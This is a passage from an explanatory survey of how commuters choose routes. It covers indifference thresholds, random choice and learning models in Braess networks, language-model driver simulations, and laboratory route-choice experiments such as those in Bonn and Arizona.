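Those who switched saved an average of 13 per cent of their travel time, or 1.9 minutes, while those who did not would have saved 5.4 per cent, or about a minute. Di and colleagues then estimated the band that best explained who switched. Its mean was 6.56 per cent of travel time, a little over a minute on the average trip of 17.5 minutes. In their fitted model, the probability of switching is about 19 per cent for a commuter who can save 2 per cent, 50 per cent for one who can save 5 per cent, and about 82 per cent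 for one who can save 13 per cent.

The band also depends on the person. Of the 44 commuters who had regularly used the old bridge, 36 switched to the new one, compared with 11 of the 34 who had not. People who worried about driving on the bridge seemed to need larger savings, but there were only 12 of them and the statistical evidence is weak. When Di and colleagues let the band vary with old habits, worry and the size of the saving, it ranged from about 1 to 19 per cent. Age, income, race and gender made no detectable difference.

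These numbers don't explain the missing traffic, because bridge users in the sample rose from 44 before the collapse to 47 after the reopening. Sample selection may be the reason, since the analysis left out everyone for whom the new bridge saved no time. It did include eight former users who stayed away although the bridge would have been faster, as Guo and Liu's explanation requires.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Di and colleagues had no travel times on the new route for the 31 people who stayed away, so they calculated them from other participants' average speeds. The data also can't distinguish a commuter who ignores a saving from one who doesn't notice it. The model assumes that errors in judging the saving vary as much as the bands themselves. Parthasarathi, Levinson and Hochmair (2013) point out in *Network Structure and Travel Time Perception* that misjudgement is common even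 for the trip between home and work. Drivers also choose routes for reasons other than speed. Carrion and Levinson (2011) found in *A Model of Bridge Choice Across the Mississippi River in Minneapolis* that time savings and reliability were the main reasons for choosing the new bridge.

Di and colleagues compare their result with an earlier laboratory experiment, in which the band was 19 per cent for choices before the trip and 18 per cent for choices during it. The difference is large enough to change policy. On Lou and colleagues' nine-junction network, the toll designed for a 20 per cent band would beat the standard toll in the worst case if drivers behaved as in the laboratory, but not if they had the average band from Minneapolis. Individual trips also suggest that most people tolerate only limited delays: on almost 90 per cent of trips in the same region, drivers took a route less than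 5 minutes slower than the fastest, according to Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*

### The threshold in the simulated Braess network

The simulated drivers of Bittihn and Schadschneider also had an indifference band. They switched routes only if the differences in expected travel time between all pairs of routes added up to more than 10 steps. *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess’ Paradox* calls them boundedly rational for this reason.

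With three routes, this sum is twice the gap between the slowest and the fastest, so a threshold of 10 allows a gap of only 5 steps. In the 248-car network with the new road, trips at the user optimum took 895 to 978 steps, so the allowed gap was about 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of the trip, or 5 to 6 seconds on a 17.5-minute commute. Without the new road there are only two routes and one difference, so the allowed gap was 10 steps on a trip of about 764, or 1.3 per cent.

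The average band from Minneapolis would be about 50 steps without the new road, five times the simulated band, and 59 to 64 steps with it, about twelve times the simulated band. The simulated drivers therefore responded to much smaller time differences than commuters seem to, which may partly explain why they did not settle with live information.

When the physicists searched for user optima, they accepted travel-time gaps of almost 50 steps, which is close to the average saving below which human drivers don't switch routes. In the mixed user optimum of the 248-car network, the gap was 39 steps on a trip of about 895, or 4.4 per cent. The simulated drivers had reason to switch routes, but many real commuters would have ignored a saving that small.

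A larger band would probably not have kept drivers off the new road, though. When the cars are split evenly between the two old routes and nobody is on the new one, the travel-time formula gives about 764 steps for the old routes and 290 for the new one, a saving of about 60 per cent that no plausible band would cover. Whether indifference prevents the Braess paradox thus depends on how much time the new road seems to save the first drivers who try it.

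### How indifference can stop traffic from swinging

Drivers also overreact less if they ignore small time differences. Under the earlier rule, in which k drivers switch for every minute of difference, traffic that started with 15 drivers on the main road swung between 15 and 9 forever when k was 0.4. If drivers instead respond only to the part of the difference that exceeds 10 minutes, the swings stop. With 15 drivers on the main road, it is 15 minutes slower, so 5 minutes count and two drivers switch. With 13, the difference is 5 minutes, which is within the 10-minute band, so nobody moves. Traffic settles from any starting split even at k = 0.5, where the earlier rule made the swings grow until the main road was full.

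This works because the band reduces the number of drivers who switch. If drivers instead ignore differences up to 10 minutes but respond to the whole of any larger difference, six drivers switch at k = 0.4 and traffic swings between 15 and 9 as before. This second kind of band prevents small swings but doesn't stop large ones.

When Guo and Liu varied the band from 1 to 30 per cent of the trip time on their three roads, wider bands made traffic change more smoothly from day to day and settle more easily. But when traffic moved halfway towards the acceptable split each day, it settled both during and after the lane closure only with a 30 per cent band, which they consider unrealistic. With a 15 per cent band, it kept swinging during the closure and settled after the lane reopened. A band of the size estimated in Minneapolis would be too narrow to settle traffic that reacts this strongly.

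The 2017 paper *Rational behavior adjustment process with boundedly rational user equilibrium* proves that a class of day-to-day adjustment processes with an indifference band is stable if the travel time on each road depends only on the traffic on that road. This condition fails, for example, where cars on one street have to wait for cars on another.

Differences between drivers probably help as well. If everyone had the same band, nobody would react until the difference in travel time reached it, and then everyone could react at once. In the distribution that Di and colleagues fitted, half of the commuters have a band below 5 per cent and about one in six has a band above 10 per cent, so the number of drivers with a reason to switch rises gradually as the difference grows. However, these estimates describe which route commuters used most often over several weeks, so we can't tell from them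 how many would switch on any one morning.

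## Does choosing routes at random help or hurt?

Drivers who choose routes at random keep changing the traffic on each route, unlike drivers who ignore small savings. Most of the simulations so far included some random choice. It can steady traffic when drivers would otherwise overreact, and in a Braess network it can make trips quicker than they are at the user optimum. Where the user optimum is already close to the best possible, random choice makes trips slightly slower.

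### Errors, trials and noise

A driver's choice can look random for three reasons:

- He misjudges travel times and takes what he wrongly believes to be the fastest route. This happens mostly when routes are close, since few people mistake a 60-minute trip for a 30-minute one.
- He tries another route on purpose to find out whether it has improved. This is exploration, and it costs time today but may shorten later trips.
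- He has a reason unrelated to travel time, such as a missed exit or a parcel to drop off. This noise is as likely to put him on a slow route as on a fast one.

Random route choices in simulations often combine trials with noise. When Bittihn and Schadschneider's simulated drivers picked a route at random, they ignored travel time but remembered the result.

### Drivers who misjudge travel times

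In 1977 Carlos Daganzo and Yosef Sheffi extended the user optimum to allow for drivers' errors. In their stochastic user equilibrium, no driver believes a better route exists, though some are wrong (Sun and Li 2025, *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*).

Modellers often calculate it with the logit rule, which makes the share of drivers on each route proportional to exp(−s × travel time). The number s is the drivers' sensitivity to time. On the main road and the side road, the main road takes 5x − 60 minutes longer when x drivers use it, so

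x = 18 / (1 + exp(s(5x − 60))).

The unknown x is on both sides of the equation because route choices and travel times depend on each other. The table gives the solutions, again with each car representing many.

| Sensitivity s | Drivers on main road | Main road time | Side road time | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 24 | 39 | 31.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 28.1 | 32.8 | 29.9 |
| 0.39 | 11.7 | 29.4 | 31.0 | 29.9 |
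| 1 | 11.9 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| very large | 12 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When s is zero, drivers ignore travel time and split evenly. As s grows, the split approaches the user optimum. The logit rule follows exactly if each driver's errors are independent and follow the skewed Gumbel distribution. The error in comparing two roads then has a standard deviation of about 1.8/s minutes. At s = 0.1, that is 18 minutes, which seems far too much for a 30-minute trip. At s = 0.39, the value estimated for commuters in Ann Arbor, it is under 5 minutes.

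Moderate errors shorten the average trip slightly because they push traffic towards an even split, and on these roads the system optimum happens to lie between the even split and the user optimum.

The rule gives only the share of drivers on each route, so it doesn't determine whether traffic settles. If each driver makes the same error every day, nobody switches and the split stays constant. If errors change daily, the split keeps varying, and with few drivers the resulting bunching makes trips slightly longer, as in the mixed user optimum.

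Random choice can also stop traffic from swinging. Hussain, Belardinelli and Paccagnan proved for a broad class of games that exploration brings a common learning method close to an equilibrium (*The impact of exploration on convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics*). On the two roads, if drivers remember only yesterday's times and follow the logit rule, traffic settles only when s is below about 0.046. At that limit, 10.5 drivers take the main road and the side road takes 7.5 minutes longer, so enough randomness to steady these drivers also keeps them well away from the user optimum.

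On real maps, the logit rule is known to put too many drivers on routes that largely overlap. If three routes take equal time but two of them differ by only one block, the rule puts a third of the drivers on each, although most people would see two alternatives and split about evenly between them.

### When other drivers make up for random choices

A fixed share of random choices often leaves average flows unchanged, because the drivers who pay attention to travel times make up the difference. Suppose that each day a tenth of the 18 drivers pick a road by tossing a coin. On average that is 1.8 drivers, 0.9 on each road. If 11.1 of the others take the main road and 5.1 the side road, the totals are still 12 and 6, and both roads take 30 minutes.

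Other drivers can compensate for the coin-tossers until the coin-tossers alone put more drivers on a road than the user optimum allows. At the user optimum, the side road carries a third of all drivers. Half of the coin-tossers take it, so they exceed that third only when more than two thirds of all drivers choose at random.

If nobody uses a route in the user optimum, the other drivers cannot compensate for those who choose it at random, because none of them are on it to switch away. In the 248-car Braess network, a tenth of the drivers choose among three routes at random, so about 8 take the long-first route in every round, although nobody takes it in the pure user optimum. This helps the other drivers by leaving fewer cars on the crowded short road at the start.

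Random choice hurts in the 156-car network, where every car takes the new route at the user optimum. It puts about 10 cars on the slower old routes, which lengthens the average trip by about 6 steps, or 1 per cent.

### When coin-tossers do better than learners

In their 2006 review, *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, De Martino and Marsili used "zero-intelligence agents", who act randomly and independently, as a benchmark for whether learning helps. On the two roads, 18 drivers who choose by coin toss take 32.75 minutes on average. That is worse than the user optimum, but far better than the 54 minutes the 18 drivers took when they all followed an out-of-date display.

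The same two physicists and a colleague had tested the comparison on a city map. De Martino, Marsili and Mulet (2003), in *Adaptive drivers in a model of urban traffic*, simulated drivers on a square grid of 200 streets. Each driver makes the same trip every day and has two possible routes, both 50 streets long. The learning rule works as follows:

1. Each route has a score, and the driver chooses by the logit rule applied to the scores. In most runs the sensitivity was infinite, so he always took the route with the higher score.
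2. At the end of the day, the score of each route falls in proportion to the number of cars on its streets. Scores add up over all past days and never fade.
3. For the route he did not take, the driver's information contains an error. Its average depends on a parameter η, which has nothing to do with the learning rate of the earlier models. At η = 0 he judges the other route correctly on average, above zero he thinks it better than it was, and below zero worse.

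With η = 0 and no other error, the outcome depended on the number of drivers per street. Below about three, learners spread over the streets more evenly than random drivers, and traffic varied less. Above three, every street had the same average number of cars, so no route stayed better than the others for long. Drivers kept switching, and the number of cars on each street varied much more from day to day than with random drivers. If the time to drive a street is proportional to the number of cars on it, this variation makes the total travel time longer than with random drivers, even though the averages are equal across streets.

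The swings come partly from drivers overlooking their own effect on traffic. At the user optimum of the two roads, a main-road driver may think that the side road would take no longer, because he ignores the 3 minutes that his own car would add to it. In De Martino and colleagues' model, drivers at η = −2 correct for this by adding the right amount of traffic to their estimate for the route they did not take. Each driver then settled on one route, and traffic reached a Nash equilibrium. In heavy traffic many such equilibria exist, and the drivers' starting scores determine which one they reach.

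Errors that differ from driver to driver also helped. With 1,024 drivers, about five per street, learners with randomly wrong information about the other route could do better than random drivers, because they no longer all switched routes at the same time. Larger errors made them equivalent to random drivers. The errors have to be independent, so an app that showed everyone the same wrong information would not help.

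The grid has equally long routes and no capacity limits, so the threshold of three drivers per street does not apply to a real city.

### Why a few random trips can beat the user optimum

Random choice can have a surprising benefit in a Braess network. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax simulated 100 drivers over 100,000 rounds in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025). Each of the two old routes takes 1 unit of time plus the share of drivers on its narrow road. The new route uses both narrow roads and takes a time equal to the sum of their shares. At the user optimum, everyone takes the new route and each trip takes 2 units. At the system optimum, drivers split evenly between the old routes and each trip takes 1.5 units.

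The drivers use Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Here it amounts to the weighted-average memory described earlier, except that a driver updates only his memory of the route he has just taken. He takes the route he remembers as fastest, but 1 per cent of the time he picks one at random.

A small share of random choices barely shortens the average trip by itself. If 1 per cent of drivers chose at random and everyone else took the new route, the average trip would take 1.993 units, so random choices at that rate cannot explain a large gain. With 10 per cent choosing at random, it would take 1.94. If all drivers chose at random, it would take only 1.56, because the user optimum of this network is so poor.

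The gain comes from combining rare trials with out-of-date memories. Average times rise gradually to 2, drop suddenly towards 1.5 and then rise again. Carissimo and colleagues trace these cycles to the delay with which drivers update their memories. In outline:

1. When everyone is on the new route, it takes 2 units. The old routes would also take 2, but many drivers remember them from a time when trips there were shorter.
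2. Those drivers switch to an old route. So many leave at about the same time that trips become shorter for everyone, which seems to confirm their choice.
3. The new route is now the fastest, but a driver finds this out only when he tries it, which happens by chance once in about 300 trips.
4. Drivers therefore return to the new route little by little, and each return slows the others, until everyone is back at 2 units.

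The drivers do not need a favorable starting point, since they left the user optimum even when Carissimo and colleagues started them all there. They are not near a user optimum in any of the good phases, because whenever two or more drivers share an old route, each could save time by moving to the new one. Their trips are shorter because they are slow to notice this.

Better information removes the benefit. When drivers learned the times of untried routes as fast as those of their own routes, the cycles disappeared and everyone stayed at the user optimum, where trips were longest. Each driver still gained from using this information, so none had a reason to refuse it.

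The benefit also depends on how fast drivers learn. Average trips were shortest at learning rates between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.01, traffic stayed near the user optimum for long periods between the drops. The rate of 0.024 estimated for Ann Arbor commuters is much closer to 0.01, though that estimate assumes that people learn the times on all routes. Carissimo and colleagues also found no learning rate or exploration rate that all drivers would keep if each could choose their own. When everyone else learned at a rate of 0.6, a single driver did best at about 0.01, because a long memory averages out the others' erratic choices. When everyone else explored 1 per cent of the time, a single driver gained by exploring more.

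### What remains when exploration fades

People may stop trying other routes once they know a city. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, tested this on the same network with 100 to 900 drivers, a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate that fell to zero over 10,000 rounds. The average travel time settled at a value shorter than at the user optimum but longer than at the system optimum, so part of the benefit remained after exploration stopped.

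This likely happens because some drivers stop exploring while they still believe the new route is slow, so they never find out that it would save them time. Traffic can therefore settle away from the user optimum even though each driver takes the route they believe is fastest.

Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan mainly wanted to steer such drivers with signals. Before each trip, a driver saw one of several signals and kept a separate memory for each signal. Random signals made trips longer, and with only three of them, traffic ended at the user optimum. With 93 signals, chosen by a program that knew every driver's memories, traffic came very close to the system optimum. No real navigation service knows that much, and the researchers call the assumption that the program does very restrictive.

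*Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) describes software that learns to recommend routes that reduce total travel time. On Braess's original network with six cars, it reached the system optimum of 83 minutes per driver after about 240 training rounds. Software that learns for all drivers can therefore lead to a different traffic pattern than software that learns for a single driver on the same roads.

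### Drivers who explore less than others

So far all drivers have explored equally often, but poorer people may have less time and money to try new routes. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2025), in *Understanding Fairness in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, cite evidence that residents of low-income neighbourhoods explore less, and gave two groups of Q-learning drivers different exploration rates. The groups start from different places and travel through a Braess network to the same destination.

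In theory, both groups always have equal trips, which take 1.5 units without any new road and 2 units with the connecting road. A second new road, from one group's starting point to the other's, gives the first group three more routes but does not change the user optimum. In the simulations, however, the group that explored less could end up with longer trips. A new road could widen this gap even when the usual measure of inefficiency, the ratio of the user optimum to the system optimum, stayed the same. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, a 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, let commuters learn at different speeds and again found that differences in how people adapt create inequality. A planner who knows only the user optimum would miss these inequalities.

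### Drivers simulated by language models

Some researchers now simulate drivers with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, instead of fixed rules. The model takes a description of recent trips and outputs a choice. Running one model per driver is slow and expensive, so Sun and Li used one representative agent, run by DeepSeek-V3.1, for each group of drivers with the same start and destination. The agent keeps a probability for each route, and the simulation sends that share of the group along it.

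Sun and Li measured the distance from the user optimum by the share of total travel time that drivers would save if all of them took the currently fastest route and travel times did not change. On the two roads, this gap is zero at 12 and 6 and about 12 per cent at 13 and 5. They ran 50 simulated days on three test networks, the largest of which was Sioux Falls, with 528 pairs of start and destination. They compared several ways of updating the probabilities:

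- In two versions the language model set the new probabilities itself. Traffic kept swinging after 50 days and the gap stayed well above zero. The one exception was a version that first named the routes to use more and then set the probabilities. On Sioux Falls its gap quickly fell to about 2 per cent and stayed there.
- In the version Sun and Li propose, the model only names the routes to use more. A fixed rule then shifts probability towards them, by a third of what the other routes hold on the first day and by about a fiftieth after 50 days. Traffic came close to the user optimum on all three networks and hardly moved after about ten days.

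The shrinking step probably explains most of the settling. When Sun and Li kept the same steps but replaced the language model with a program that always named the fastest route, traffic settled about equally well. Steps that shrink towards zero also force traffic to settle somewhere, so settling alone is weak evidence about how the simulated drivers behave. The simulation also turns probabilities directly into the share of drivers on each route, so its drivers never bunch by chance as 18 real people would.

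Besides the fastest route, the language model sometimes picked one that was nearly as fast and had recently improved. At other times it picked none because the difference was tiny. This resembles an indifference band, although nobody programmed one.

Sun and Li also review an experiment in which language-model drivers reached equal travel times on two routes within 20 days, but in another, with two identical routes, the drivers kept switching. Language models also seem to be poor at choosing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each option a third of the time, they may favour some options. This could make it hard for them to reach a mixed user optimum without a separate program that picks routes at random.

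When Sun and Li added tolls, the simulated drivers moved away from the user optimum calculated from time and money. In one test, 45 per cent took a free road and 55 per cent took a faster toll road. Adding a third road that was slower and more expensive than the toll road should have changed nothing. But about 1 per cent of the drivers took it, and the share on the original toll road rose to 66 per cent. Shoppers often show the same bias, called the decoy effect, when a clearly worse product makes a similar one look attractive. Sun and Li recommend studying real drivers where the two methods disagree, and do not treat their result as a forecast.

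## Do people reach the user optimum in laboratory route-choice games?

In laboratory route-choice games, researchers fix the number of drivers and set the travel times by formula, so they can calculate the user optimum exactly. They pay people to choose routes repeatedly. Average traffic comes close to the user optimum, often within a few rounds, but many subjects are usually still switching routes when the game ends.

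### Two hundred trips on two roads

The main road and the side road come from an experiment at the University of Bonn. Selten and colleagues ran twelve sessions with 18 subjects each, mostly law and economics students. Each subject chose a road 200 times in about an hour and a half. A trip earned 40 Taler, the experiment's currency, minus the travel time. A Taler was worth 0.015 German marks, so someone who always got the 30-minute trip of the user optimum would earn 30 marks, plus a fixed payment of 13 marks.

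The subjects in *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* (Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2003) did not know the travel-time formulas. Their leaflet, which the paper reprints, told them only that traffic slows both roads and that the main road is faster when both carry the same number of cars. In six sessions they learned the travel time on their own road after each round, like commuters who rely on personal memory. In the other six they also saw the time on the other road.

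| Per round | Own road only | Both roads | Pure user optimum | Mixed user optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number on side road | 5.98 | 6.06 | 6 | 5.72 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.78 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Subjects who change roads | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Mean payoff in Taler | 9.11 | 9.24 | 10 | 8.8 |

On average, the subjects came very close to the user optimum of 6 people on the side road. The median number there was 6 in every session, and the session means all lay between 5.85 and 6.17. But the number never settled, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94 in every session and continued variation at the end. In one session the payoffs ranged from −17 to 28, so 15 of the 18 subjects must have taken the side road in some round. Their trips took 57 minutes, while the three people on the main road needed 12. Selten and colleagues argue that 200 rounds, an unusually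 long game, should have been enough to reveal any tendency to settle.

The average trip took just under 31 minutes instead of 30, and the variation measured by the standard deviations in the table accounts for nearly all of the difference. A subject who never changed roads would have avoided this loss, because the average time on each road was almost exactly 30 minutes. That subject would have earned only 2 to 3 marks more over the whole session, so subjects had little incentive to find this out.

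### Were the subjects choosing at random?

A mixed user optimum would also produce numbers that vary around the right average. Selten and colleagues reject this explanation for three reasons, all visible in the table. If every subject took the main road with probability 0.68, fewer people would use the side road than in any of the twelve sessions, the numbers would vary more than in any session, and subjects would change roads 72 per cent more often than they did. They conclude that fluctuations around the pure user optimum describe the data much better.

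Their test covers only the mixed user optimum in which everybody uses the same probabilities. In another user optimum, five subjects always take the main road, two always take the side road and the other 11 take the main road with probability 0.66. The number of people on each road would then have a standard deviation of 1.57, and about 4.9 subjects would change roads per round, both within the range of the twelve sessions. But an average of only 5.74 people would take the side road, below every session mean, so this user optimum does not fit the data either.

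If 18 people took the side road independently with probability one third, the standard deviation of the number on that road would be 2. The number varies more than that when many people rush to whichever road was faster, as in the simulations of overreaction, but in Bonn it varied less. The subjects therefore seem to have differed in their habits or corrected imbalances mildly, and there is little sign that they overreacted as a group.

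### Why more feedback helped only a little

Subjects who saw the times of both roads changed roads about 11 per cent less often than those who saw only their own, and the number of drivers on each road varied slightly less. They gained about 0.13 minutes per trip. Selten and colleagues suggest that people who see only their own road's time change more often because they have to try the other road from time to time to find out how long it takes.

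The extra feedback does not solve the coordination problem, though. Everyone can see from yesterday's times that the side road was too crowded, but not which of the people on it should leave, so each person still has to guess what the other 17 will do.

This may also be why subjects who changed roads more often earned less. The correlation appeared in all twelve sessions and was stronger when subjects saw the travel times on both roads. It does not prove that changing roads lowered earnings, because people may change roads after a run of bad trips. Better evidence comes from later experiments on a different network. Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014), in *Route vs. Segment*, regressed each round's payoff on whether the subject had just switched and found that people earned less in rounds when they had switched.

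### Direct and contrary responders

Selten and colleagues distinguish two responses to a crowded road. A direct responder switches roads, expecting the crowding to continue the next day. A contrary responder stays, expecting others to switch. After a good trip, a contrary responder leaves the road, expecting the good trip to attract others.

To measure this, they counted how often each subject changed roads or stayed after payoffs below 10, the payoff at the user optimum, and after payoffs above 10. From the four counts they calculated a Yule coefficient, a number between −1 and 1:

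Q = (c₋s₊ − c₊s₋) / (c₋s₊ + c₊s₋)

Here c counts route changes and s counts stays, with a minus for rounds after a bad payoff and a plus for rounds after a good one. Someone who changes route after 40 of 80 bad trips and 10 of 80 good ones has Q = 0.75 and is a direct responder. If the 40 and 10 were swapped, Q would be −0.75.

Selten and colleagues classed subjects with a coefficient above 0.5 as direct responders and those below −0.5 as contrary responders. They found that 44 per cent were direct, 14 per cent were contrary and 42 per cent were neither. More subjects had extreme coefficients than middling ones, which would be unlikely if everyone reacted to bad trips in the same haphazard way. Four subjects never changed roads, so they have no coefficient.

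*Contrarians do better*, a similar day-to-day experiment, also found more direct than contrary responders, and the contrary ones had shorter trips on average. One would expect this when they are the minority, because direct responders crowd the road that was fast in the last round. The advantage would disappear if everyone became contrary. Here too, traffic reached the user optimum several times but did not stay there.

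*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) suggests that the mix of responses depends on who is playing. Groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixed groups choose between two identical roads, each of which takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone is on it. Given the same warning, people take the road that was less crowded in the last round, a direct response, while AI agents avoid it. A group of only such agents would crowd onto the road that was already busier.

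### A learning model that fits the Bonn data

Selten and colleagues then asked whether simple learning could produce these patterns. Their simulated players choose among four strategies: take the main road, take the side road, respond directly, or respond contrarily. Each player picks a strategy with probability proportional to its score, then adds the payoff to that score. If the payoff is negative, the player instead adds its size to the scores of the other strategies.

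The four starting scores are the only free parameters. Selten and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated sessions for each of 12,100 combinations of scores and looked for combinations whose averages fell within the range of the twelve real sessions on six measures, including the mean and the variation on the side road, the number of road changes and the Yule coefficients. The only combination that met this test was 4 for the main road, 3 for the side road, 3 for direct and 2 for contrary.

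These starting scores are small compared with a typical payoff of about 10, so early luck matters. One good trip on the main road raises its score from 4 to 14 and makes it by far the most likely choice. After 200 rounds the scores add up to about 1,800, and another payoff of 10 hardly changes the choice probabilities. Players who start identical therefore end up with different habits. Their learning steps shrink over time, as the convergence proofs for drivers with personal memory require, but traffic doesn't settle because players still pick strategies by chance and some strategies involve changing roads.

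Selten and colleagues chose the model's starting scores to match the same six measures they then used to test it, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The model also uses only a player's own payoffs, so it cannot explain why feedback on both roads made a difference.

### Does the Braess paradox happen to real people?

The Braess paradox is a harder test, because subjects who reach the user optimum earn less than subjects who don't. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) ran two experiments on networks of different shapes, with and without the extra road, to see whether the paradox would fade as subjects gained experience.

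*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) contains a version of their instructions for AI agents. Eighteen drivers travel from O to D for 40 rounds, through either L or R. On the roads from O to L and from R to D, each driver's cost is 10 points times the number of drivers on that road. The other two roads always cost 210 points. Without an extra road, nine drivers take each route, and each driver's total cost is 90 + 210 = 300 points.

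If the city adds a free road from L to R, a driver at L can either pay 210 points to go straight to D, or cross to R and pay at most 180 for the last road, the cost when all 18 drivers use it. Similarly, at the start, the road to R costs 210 and the road to L costs at most 180. The new route is therefore the cheapest choice whatever the others do. At the user optimum all 18 drivers take it, and each pays 180 + 180 = 360 points, 20 per cent more than before.

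Rapoport and colleagues found that the paradox did not weaken as players gained experience. Players converged on the routes of the user optimum in the enlarged network, although their earnings fell sharply. This is easier than it sounds in a network like the one above, because each player can find the best route without guessing who else will take it.

Gisches and Rapoport, in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (2012), compared groups whose players learned everyone's choices and payoffs with groups whose players learned only their own payoff. Average choices approached the user optimum in both, with and without the added road. By contrast, the simulated Q-learning drivers of Carissimo and colleagues kept drifting away from a similar user optimum when they learned only about their own route.

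*The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, by Mark, Seale and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which some roads become cheaper for each user as more people share them, while others become more expensive. In nine of ten sessions without the added link, subjects coordinated on the best equilibrium for the group. With the link, many moved to the new route and the average cost per person rose by 37 per cent. This happened whether players chose at the same time or one after another.

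### Eight routes and over three billion equilibria

Mak and colleagues built a network whose user optimum is practically impossible for students to work out, though a careful student might do so on two roads. The network has 12 road segments and eight routes, most of which share segments with others. Ten groups of 18 students at the University of Arizona played 50 rounds each, and every student received 140 tokens per trip minus the cost of travel.

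At the user optimum, subjects use six of the eight routes and every trip costs 100 tokens. The number of subjects on each route is fixed, but there are over 3.3 billion ways to assign the 18 subjects to match those numbers.

In five of the experiment's ten groups, subjects committed to a whole route before setting off. In the other five, they chose one segment at a time, and at each junction they saw how many people had reached each point of the network. This live information had no delay because everyone moved in step. All groups saw the full results after each round.

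| Per round | Whole route in advance | Segment by segment | User optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the busiest route | 7.55 | 7.69 | 8 |
| People on the two routes that should be empty | 1.37 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Total travel cost | 2,038 | 2,001 | 1,800 |
| Route changes per subject in 50 rounds | 28.5 | 24.4 | 0 |

In both conditions, the average number on each route came close to the user optimum early in the session and stayed there. Subjects with live information used it, since their choice at a junction depended on how many others had arrived there, but average traffic was nearly the same with and without it. Mak and colleagues suggest that a group of people who make the same trip every day may therefore need little live information, if they learn afterwards what traffic was like and no accidents or bad weather interfere.

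Although average flows were close to the user optimum, total travel cost was 11 to 13 per cent higher than at the user optimum, because small deviations on every segment added up. Subjects switched routes less often as the game went on, but about 40 per cent still switched in the last rounds. People who picked a route independently each round, in the user-optimum proportions, would switch about 73 per cent of the time, so the subjects had formed some habits, but not firm ones.

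Mak and colleagues fitted a learning model in which only the last round counts. Subjects are more likely to choose a route the less it would have cost in that round. The model also includes a regret effect, which gives extra appeal to routes that would have been cheaper than the one taken, and inertia, which gives the route just taken a bonus whatever it cost. They estimated that another route would have had to be about 77 tokens cheaper, on a trip of about 100, to be as attractive as repeating the last choice. Inertia was stronger with live information. It also grew in the second half of the session, which fits the drop in switching.

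This model's weak point is probably that it gives everyone the same inertia. At the user optimum, where no other route looks better, the fitted model predicts that subjects repeat their route about half the time and otherwise spread over the remaining seven. Of the eight people on the busiest route, about four would leave and fewer than one would arrive, so the number there would fall to about five within a round. In the experiment, that route kept more than seven people on average. Some subjects chose one favourite route more than half the time from early on, and these personal habits are a likely reason the averages stayed steady.

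*An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* tested whether information during the trip can make travel worse for everybody. Its data also suggest that subjects begin the game with opinions about the routes, although most models assume they have none. Wu and colleagues' model described the choices better when it allowed for these initial opinions.

### Information that hurts first and helps later

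The experiments in Bonn and Arizona always told subjects at least the exact time or cost of their own trip, but real commuters often can't tell how much of a bad trip was due to traffic. *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, starts from this uncertainty. Noussair and Qiao (2025) give the details in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*.

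Six people choose between route a, which costs one point per driver on it, and route b, which costs two points per driver. The user optimum, which is also the system optimum, has four drivers on a and two on b, and each driver's cost is then 4 points. Each trip also earns a random amount between 6 and 16 points. Uninformed subjects see only this amount minus their cost, so they can't tell how much of the result is due to traffic. Informed subjects see their cost and the number of drivers on each route after every round.

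Each of 48 groups played three blocks of 40 rounds, one with nobody informed, one with three people informed and one with everybody informed, in varying order. The table gives the results for each group's first two blocks.

| Who is informed | Average cost, rounds 1–10 | Average cost, rounds 31–40 | Standard deviation on route a, rounds 1–10 | Standard deviation on route a, rounds 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
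| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Three of six | 4.57 | 4.44 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Everybody | 4.72 | 4.34 | 1.15 | 0.82 |

All three versions passed the average test, with an average of about four people on route a. Costs differed because that number varied more in some versions than in others. At first the fully informed groups had the most variation and the highest cost, probably because too many people moved to the better route at once. Later they had the least variation and the lowest cost.

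The improvement also appears in the fastest-route test. With six people, only a split of four and two leaves nobody with a reason to switch. In the first block, fully informed groups were at this split in about a quarter of the early rounds and about 55 per cent of the late ones, and when they were at it, they stayed for the next round about 70 per cent of the time. Groups without information were at this split in about a third of both early and late rounds, and stayed only a third of the time. So information helped people recognise the user optimum and stay there.

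The late advantage of full information comes mainly from the 36 groups in China. In the 12 American groups, full information did no better than informing half the drivers, though with so few groups the difference may be chance. The order of play also complicates the comparison. Groups did clearly better without information when that was their third block, after they had played with information, so they seem to have kept something they learned.

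Noussair and Qiao compared two kinds of learning model. In the first, each route has a score that rises with past payoffs, and players forget faster when the others' behaviour changes. In the second, the small sample model, players recall a few past rounds at random and take the route that did better in them. The small sample model fit the data better, and it fit best when players recalled only about two or three rounds, far fewer than the 30 trips that Bittihn and Schadschneider's simulated drivers remembered. People who decide on so little evidence will often disagree about which route is better and keep changing their minds.

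Both models predict that informed drivers pay more than uninformed drivers when half the group is informed, but in the first block the informed drivers paid less, 4.49 points against 4.63.

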